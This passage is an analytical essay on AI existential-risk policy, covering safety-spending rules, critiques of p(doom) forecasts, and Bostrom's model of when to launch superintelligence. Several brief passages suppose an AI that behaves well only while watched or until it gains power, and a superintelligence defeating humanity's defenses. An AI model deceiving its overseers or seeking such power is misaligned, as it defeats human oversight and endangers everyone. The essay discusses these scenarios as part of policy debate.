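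A 1% chance is also not tiny by the standards of ordinary safety work. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, suggests that the Pascalian worry should not apply to anything more likely than one in a million. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the airliner can almost always land on its other engine. Pilots still practice for engine failure and plan for it before each takeoff, and people admire them for it. Astronomers track asteroids even though Lewis puts the chance of a collision that would devastate the planet at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

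A high risk of disaster does not fully answer the objection, however, because the relevant probability is that of making a difference. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, asks readers to imagine that God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but anyone who hands over the wallet has still been mugged, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

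Thornley thinks many individuals have a reasonable chance of influencing what happens with AI, since they are only a few acquaintances away from presidents and heads of AI companies. That is debatable for any one person choosing a career, but a government could much more plausibly change the outcome. If Shulman and Thornley's assumption is right, the package they propose would lower the risk by one in 1,000, which is a thousand times Lewis's threshold.

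### How much would the money reduce the risk?

The more serious objection is that nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. Jones calls the 0.01 in his rule plausible but gives no data for it. Shulman and Thornley defend their 0.1 percentage points by claiming that, if we imagine a large number of worlds like ours, their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points, under a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley expect from their package, although their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war.

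More elaborate models have the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a company that shifts computing power into safety research during a period of rapid progress. In his main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The scenario is built on people's judgments about risk, and Gan does not offer these figures as estimates of the true probabilities. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows that a regulator who wants to guarantee both a limit on risk and a deadline for development must first know the minimum that safety research could achieve.

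The best reply is that a government doesn't need to know exactly how much the spending would reduce the risk, only to have good reason to think the reduction is large enough to justify the cost. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP. That is roughly $300 per American. At $10 million a life, a year's spending breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of death by about one in 33,000, for instance from 1% to 0.997%.

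The effect doesn't have to be certain either. If the year's work had a one in ten chance of lowering the risk by 0.03 points and otherwise did nothing, it would still break even. But the calculation also has to include the chance that the spending does harm. Gan notes that real safety research can also make AI more capable, and if it brought dangerous systems closer, it might raise the risk.

This makes the argument strongest for the first few billion dollars, which can go to the most promising work. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply after that, partly because safety measures overlap. If one measure has already halved a risk, a second that halves it again removes only half as much risk as the first did. The case for spending 15% of GDP is therefore much weaker than the case for spending several times what the world spends now.

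### Spending on safety and restricting products

A good argument for spending money on safety doesn't by itself justify keeping products off the market. Jones asks how much to spend "assuming A.I. will be developed", and in his slides he leaves open whether slowing down would be a good way to reduce the risk.

Safety research costs money, while a restriction can also cause deaths if it delays a useful product, and each life lost counts at the same $10 million. Suppose a restriction lowers every American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With 340 million Americans, that saves 340,000 expected lives. If the restriction also delays by four years a treatment that would have saved 100,000 Americans a year, it causes 400,000 deaths and does more harm than good.

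Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures, which is one reason they prefer cost-benefit analysis to a policy that puts future generations first. Jones himself found in an earlier paper (2024) that people might rationally accept quite large risks of extinction if AI greatly reduced deaths from disease.

It can be hard to devote resources to safety without slowing AI down. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, a chip used for safety research cannot serve customers or help build a stronger model at the same time. Gan compares two ways of freeing up chips. Taking them from customers worsens service for a while but does not delay new capabilities, while taking them from research on stronger models delays everything those models would provide. In his main scenario, customers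 give up the equivalent of about two months of service, and the risk falls to within one percentage point of the level under the best policy he tested, which also slows research.

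## The case that catastrophe probabilities should not guide policy

Jones's spending rule requires a probability of extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody knows this probability well enough for governments to use it. They write that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everyone would ask for the evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI, because a number looks calculated even when it is a guess.

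They object only to using these forecasts to guide public policy. They don't mind researchers making them or companies using them, and they see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a one-off event.

### Induction, deduction and judgment

A forecaster can defend a probability by induction, reasoning from past cases. For car insurers, the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, might change an estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for setting prices. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

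Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is far from anything in the historical record. Forecasters have tried to use animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but the pair argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Deduction starts from a theory instead. A poker player can work out the chance of a flush without having watched a game. Scientists combine deduction with induction to get a sound probability for an asteroid disaster of a kind no human has ever seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen. With data from nuclear tests, they can also calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

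There is no theory of how technology and governments will develop that is comparable to the physics of asteroids. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many calculations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much shakier than asteroid physics, and it doesn't address whether people could control the AGI.

That leaves personal judgment as the basis for these probabilities. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their forecasts in writing, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that the explanations were mostly speculation anyone might offer. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The forecasts also varied so much that a high estimate among the AI experts was at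 least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

### Why a good track record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record gives little reason to trust a catastrophe probability the forecaster cannot explain. They say that someone who is excellent at predicting elections has shown no skill at predicting alien landings, and that even a long record shows very little about how well a person judges tiny risks.

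Their argument depends on how contests score forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

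Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. F is clearly the better forecaster. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and their scores differ very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

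These figures depend on G's minimum, ε, which is 0.01 here. F's average advantage per forecast is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, while the effect of luck on an average of N forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Luck therefore becomes smaller than F's advantage only when N reaches about 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹² for the Brier score.

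The example overstates the problem because F and G forecast different events, and one may get luckier events. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. That is still far more than anyone will ever answer, but large exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one in a million chance. If 1% were right, about three should happen, with only a 5% chance that none would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say nobody could detect a habit of overestimating small risks. Their point about aliens is stronger, since a person could pass this test on ordinary events and still be wrong about AI.

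The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a later essay, contrasts p(doom) with an estimate by John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. The records would have shown if he was badly wrong, but neither survival nor extinction would disprove a claim that p(doom) is 30%.

This is true of 30%, but less so of extreme estimates. If someone built a superintelligence and humanity survived, a person who had put the risk at 10% would have given that outcome a 90% chance, while a person who had put it at 99.5% would have given it a 0.5% chance. The outcome would favor the first estimate over the second by a factor of 180.

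Forecasts of catastrophe also take a long time to check. The tournament's organizers tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts, a method that had worked well for forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that it will work badly for AI, because when there is little evidence to study, forecasters can score well by staying close to the last tournament's published median.

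### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters overestimate the risk. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with colleagues who agree. In AI safety circles, a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about existential risk, so people who already fear AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

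Scoring rules may also push forecasts of rare events upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to lean high. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 5%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the forecaster expects the best score from reporting the average, 1.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle value may be closer to what people normally mean by a belief. However, calculating expected deaths requires the average, so 1.7% isn't inflated for that purpose.

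They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set these aside. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers, and so must first answer the charge of exaggeration. This is a claim about the burden of proof, not evidence that the true risk is low. A list of possible biases also doesn't show whether the estimates are too high by a factor of two or a thousand.

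### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who restrict AI must be able to give the public their reasons, which they can do only if the forecasters have explained their own reasoning.

Suppose a government forbids companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify. A small firm that built its product on one might have to close, while a large company with its own model might gain customers. An official could hardly justify the ban to the small firm's owner by saying that some forecasters felt the risk of catastrophe was 5%.

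In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that some companies opposed California's AI safety bill to protect their interests, but that many scholars opposed it because they thought the government was exceeding its authority for unconvincing reasons.

The principle is harder to apply when both choices affect people who object. A company that builds a dangerous system also exposes everyone else to a risk they haven't accepted. If reasonable people can reject the belief that the system is dangerous, others can reject the belief that it is safe.

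### Policies that help whether the risk is large or small

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to earlier inventions such as electricity, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, measurements today could not settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

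They therefore want governments to fund better evidence and, in the meantime, to choose policies that help even if the danger turns out to be negligible. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Governments could support research on AI risks, hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents and build early warning systems. They could also help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, with or without AI.

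But some of their proposals would not help in every case. They favor more competition and the release of open models, which would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely or would arrive with some warning, so it depends on a judgment about probability.

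Kapoor and Narayanan defend resilience again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also for the Knight Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet observed, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure with more of these features needs stronger justification. They argue that keeping AI out of dangerous hands would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly.

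They concede that a few months could be valuable to defenders, that AI-assisted attacks pose a real risk to hospitals, schools and power grids, and that the transition will not be smooth. They also admit that the United States government has done little to build resilience.

Resilience works best against harms that leave people able to recover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to defeat all of humanity's defenses, and if they are right, safer hospital computers would make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a dangerous system would fail long before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, the company using it would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to test each system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. These tests would catch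 a system that misunderstands its instructions, but one that behaves well only until it has enough power is a harder case. For that, they rely on better methods of detecting deception, including with the help of AI.

### Can a government do without a number?

Critics reply that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. They argue that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few companies' models, so that one flaw or theft could do great damage. That is a plausible argument about the direction of the effect, much like the arguments they reject from people who fear superintelligence.

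The benefits are uncertain too. *AI as Normal Technology* says there is no reliable way to calculate what people lose when a policy makes AI less available. Uncertainty about both the risks and the benefits gives no reason to prefer permission to restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer permission because they give special weight to freedom.

Defenders of forecasting also argue that a government that declines to state a probability still acts on one. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, preventing an otherwise certain extinction would be worth $3.4 quadrillion to the United States. If its government could remove the whole risk from AI for $3.4 billion and refused because the risk was too small to justify the cost, it would be treating the risk as lower than one in a million.

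This argument is weaker than it may seem. The government might have refused because it doubted the measure would work, or because the measure violated someone's rights. To decide, it would only need to know whether the risk was above one in a million, which is easier than choosing an exact figure. Some decision rules also don't require a precise probability.

Disagreements about probability are easier to miss when people use words instead of numbers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes research in which people translated phrases about probability into numbers. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned up to 43 percentage points. "Negligible", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use, could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the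 US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would expect an optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower.

Numbers also make it easier to hold people to account. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December and 70% by February 11, so anyone can now see how their view changed and how well they did.

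Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in this way, but forecasts of earlier events can help. Suppose a skeptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down the US power grid within five years, while a worried forecaster gives 80%. Whether the attack happens would be some evidence of which one understands AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, as long as the question is clear and is about real effects rather than exam scores. The Cosmos Institute wants researchers to make claims that experiments can refute, such as whether a particular training method produces deceptive behavior.

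### Attempts to make better estimates

Some supporters of forecasting accept much of the criticism. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom helped run the 2022 tournament, write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term signs of long-term results are hard to find. They propose improving the questions and explanations as well as the forecasts.

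In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from a different problem: nobody can give a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined. They borrow a method from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The government specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction so that every insurer estimates losses from the same event.

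Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write equally detailed stories of AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what losses it would cause. An agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the results and commission another story.

Suppose the underwriters give an attack a one in 1,000 chance each year and estimate that it would cost $50 billion if it happened. The expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who had only a 20% chance of thinking of this attack on her own would, on average, leave out 80% of that, or $40 million. Each new story therefore reduces the expected loss that people overlook, although they will never imagine every disaster.

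Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to control exaggeration. The writers may produce a terrifying story, but the underwriters have no stake in it and can give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a government should not impose its strictest rules merely because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

The method doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they can work out from the value of nearby buildings and the number of people who work there. That isn't a precedent for estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack, which is the number in dispute. The mathematical model also assumes that errors in estimating losses average out to zero, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters err in the same direction.

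*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who discussed how to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some risks of losing control of AI. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what those are. Engineers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is no record of one.

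They also think many current models underestimate the total risk, because each covers only some of the ways AI could cause a disaster. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who were criticizing personal judgments about extinction. Most models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which can cause further errors. If an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each of two independent steps, the chance of completing both is 1%. But an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If the same ability decides both steps, the chance could be as high as 10%.

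Researchers can still test parts of a model, for example by giving some novice hackers access to an AI system, measuring how much better they do at a set task and comparing the result with the model's assumption. The workshop also favored using several models instead of one. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks but the same answer about which of three defenses would prevent the most. A government could then decide which defense to pay for first, but it would still need some idea of the likely damage to decide whether the danger justified banning a technology.

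## The case that delay would cost more lives than it saves

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions partly because they doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. Bostrom argues that a long delay could be a mistake even if the risk is high. He compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up. She could wait for a more skillful surgeon, though she might die before one arrives. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than the one some writers make to Russian roulette, which a healthy person can simply refuse to play.

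### A choice between now and never

In the simplest version of the argument, the world either launches superintelligence today or never does. Without it, people alive now have about 40 years left on average, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, they live about 1,400 more years if the launch succeeds and all die immediately if it fails.

Call the risk of failure x. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as

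x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Even at a 90% risk, people would have an expected 140 years left instead of 40. The limit on acceptable risk depends on how much life a success would add. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for life getting better. If each year after the launch were worth two of today's, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom does not regard a 97% risk as acceptable. When a reader took the result that way, he replied that this reading would be "highly misleading", because the calculation shows only that life expectancy goes up. People care about more than life expectancy. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

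### How long to wait

A real decision would also include the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. Suppose people die at a yearly rate m, and safety work removes a fraction k of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is now p, another year of work lowers it by about k × p. But each person has a chance m of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

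k × p > m × (1 − p)

and stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

p = m/(m + k)

With 40 years left on average, m, the yearly chance of dying, is 1/40, or 2.5%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk reaches 2.5/(2.5 + 10) = 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching 20% takes about nine years.

This simplified rule leaves out the value of the ordinary year that people live while they wait, and it treats k as a steady rate within the year. Bostrom's formula corrects both and gives a launch after 9.4 years, at 18.6% risk. The simplified rule is less accurate when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the rule gives a wait of 11 years, while his formula gives 14. The table shows some of his results.

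| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right corner, but a reader who rebuilt the model below Bostrom's post found that the formula gives 31.4.)

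An early launch makes sense if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at an intermediate pace.

The model rarely favors waiting for decades, as the case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year shows. If the world launches at once, each person has a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If it waits 9.4 years, 21% of people die first and the launch has a 19% chance of killing the rest, so each person's chance is 64%. If it waits 30 years, the risk is only 2%, but more than half of today's people have died, so each person's chance falls to 46%.

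But the death rate in this calculation is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is 0.76% of the world's population of 8.2 billion and less than a third of the model's 2.5%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most real deaths come in old age. With a death rate of 0.76%, the launch under the simple rule would come at 7% risk, after almost 20 years instead of nine. The best wait is probably between nine and 20 years, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older.

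Many people care less about years in the distant future, so Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% annually, which lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if he also assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before.

These changes matter more when safety work is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once if people value all years equally, but to wait 29 years if they discount the future by 3%. If the risk isn't falling at all, the discount changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

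### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The pace of safety work may change over time. Bostrom expects modest progress before AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system itself. Once developers have built it, they can run it in a closed environment, look for faults and use it to help with the research. In his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year. After that, progress slows further as researchers run out of easier problems.

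In one scenario, AGI is five years away, a launch today would have a 50% risk, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI is built, just long enough to get the fast safety gains, and then launch at a risk of about 20%. But if developers could build AGI immediately, doing so and then pausing for 1.3 years would be even better. The risk at launch would be higher, about 26%, but the benefits would come five years sooner.

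Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly toward AGI, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely.

He also models tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five on average. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, launching early after several passes and continuing to work after failures. Doing so shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 years to 5.1 in another.

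The advice depends on the assumption that there will be a burst of safety progress after AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous system to behave well while people are studying it. If they are right, researchers might learn little in those months, and hurrying toward AGI would just bring the danger closer. Competition also makes a long pause difficult. A company could pause safely while it was ahead of its rivals, but Bostrom says any such lead is now a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would need an agreement between companies or government action.

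### Why longer life matters more than wealth

Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models a society choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also reduces mortality.

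A rich person gains much less from another thousand dollars than a poor one does, while another year of healthy life remains valuable to both. Suppose unlimited wealth would make every year of a woman's life 20% better. She should accept at most a 17% risk of death to get it, because an 83% chance of a life 1.2 times as good is worth about as much as the life she already has. If AI doubled her remaining years instead, she could accept a risk of up to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a forecast of rapid growth does little to justify a high risk of extinction, and why the case for accepting such a risk depends mostly on medicine.

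### People who have not been born

All these calculations count only people alive now. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that if future people count as well, even a very long delay can be right as long as it lowers existential risk.

Many readers thought the new paper's conclusion depended on leaving out future people. One objected in the comments on Bostrom's post that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view isn't his considered position, but that it might form part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

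Another reader measured how much the omission matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's original model is eight months, which gives people an expected 1,120 years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that, leaving an expected 1,008 years, would wait 11 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. The best launch date moved back by at least four years in every case in the table, and launching at once was no longer the best choice in any of them. The argument for haste therefore fails for anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after they die.

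Supporters doubt that people care even that much. One of them pointed out in the same discussion that birth rates are falling around the world and that most political debate is about people alive now. He also cited a survey in which people asked directly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But that is weak evidence that they would refuse to give up a tenth of a 1,120-year life, since nobody has ever faced that choice.

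The same supporter argued that counting future people equally leads to absurd results. If more than 10²³ people might live in the future, then lowering the risk of extinction by one in 12 trillion would be worth as much as saving all 8.2 billion people alive today. He called this a "ghastly moral stance". This is a good objection to giving every possible person full weight, but not to giving them a little weight, which is all the 10% calculation requires.

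Matthew Barnett, a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that AI systems that replaced humanity might carry on civilization, whereas an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end it. If those systems had experiences that mattered morally, a utilitarian who counts all well-being equally could not assume that most of the future's value had been lost. Barnett thinks that people who want to delay AI to protect the far future often rely on an unstated preference for the human species.

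He still considers extinction a disaster for the people it would kill, so he puts people alive today first. A catastrophe would kill them, but a delay that held back medicine would also shorten their lives. He accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is very likely. If the risk is below about 15%, he thinks people alive today would be better off speeding AI up.

Critics reply that nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious, or whether they would value anything worth having. Barnett says this uncertainty favors neither side, because a civilization of AIs could also turn out better than ours. That argument seems too quick, because we already know that human lives can be worth living. People who survived could also create conscious machines later, when they understood such machines better, but extinction would remove that option. And people who aren't utilitarians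 can still want their children and their culture to outlast them.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The best time to launch varies from person to person. Suppose a woman in her late eighties has a 10% chance of dying each year, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. By the simple rule, she should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 50%. Her 20-year-old great-grandson, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%, should want to wait until it is below 1%. He would accept somewhat more risk as he got older, but would still want to wait for decades.

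Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should move faster. The best launch date would be much later if priority went instead to people who have not yet had a full life of, say, 70 good years. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age is unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to cure. Even now, old people value their time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

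People also care about each other. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

It is also uncertain who would receive the treatments. One reader asked Bostrom to imagine that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000.

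A heart patient agrees to her own operation, but a failed AI launch would kill billions of people who never agreed to it. Many of them don't want to live for centuries, some for religious reasons. Bostrom answers that he is describing the tradeoffs, not saying who should decide, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the choice to the patient. That is a fair defense of the paper, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because nobody has proposed a way for humanity to consent.

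Delay also affects people without their consent. If a government blocked research that would have cured a man's cancer, he might reasonably say it had harmed him, much as if it had stopped a surgeon from operating on him. In an exchange below Bostrom's post, a critic replied that the disease would have killed the man, and that failing to help someone is not the same as harming them. Even if the critic is right about the word "harm", a government should count the man's death against delay.

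A harsher objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model implies that it would be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% just over 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could rebuild.

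Bostrom replied that choosing people to kill may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such a lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the simple model leaves out. Those considerations could also count against a launch with a high chance of killing everyone.

### How much depends on the 1,400 years

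Bostrom admits he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk was high. The evidence that AI improves medicine today is for much smaller gains.

His timing formula also depends on how many years of life a successful launch would add. If it added only 20, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

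Suppose instead that people could live for 1,400 years, but superintelligence had only a 10% chance of making this possible and would otherwise leave lifespans unchanged. Life expectancy after a safe launch would be 40 + 10% × 1,360 = 176 years, and the highest risk of death worth taking would still be 77%. With a 1% chance, the highest risk worth taking would be 25%. A small chance of an enormous gain can therefore justify a large risk of death. This should worry anyone who rejects similar reasoning as Pascal's mugging when it is used to argue for safety.

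The comparison also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that some other treatment would soon slow aging by 90%, it might be best to wait 50 years, because most of them would live to see the launch. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although it would change his conclusion more than almost anything else he considers. Others asked about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that life-extension research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

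### What a pause might do in practice

The models are built as if a single person could set the launch date. Real governments and companies might try to pause AI and do it badly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. One that exempted national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI's abilities could jump suddenly when it ended, leaving no time to adapt. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

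Critics replied that many of Bostrom's worries describe a failed pause. A treaty that also limited chips and research, like the one MIRI's researchers drafted, would prevent the sudden jump, and governments would lift it only after they agreed that it was safe to continue or that the risk was worth taking. Such a treaty would address some of his worries but make others worse. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced worldwide ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because the work could not continue in any country.

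He is more favorable to a leading company pausing to use up its own lead, since that pause would end when a rival caught up. If American and Chinese developers were level, he thinks their governments might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centers were idle.

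## Whether near-certainty of disaster can be justified

How long Bostrom would wait depends on the initial risk, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is close to 100% for a superintelligence built by today's methods. Showing that survival is almost impossible is much harder than showing that the danger is serious. Ten separate ways of surviving, each with a 1% chance, would bring the risk down to about 90%.

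### Multiplying the steps

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reduce the question to four probabilities:

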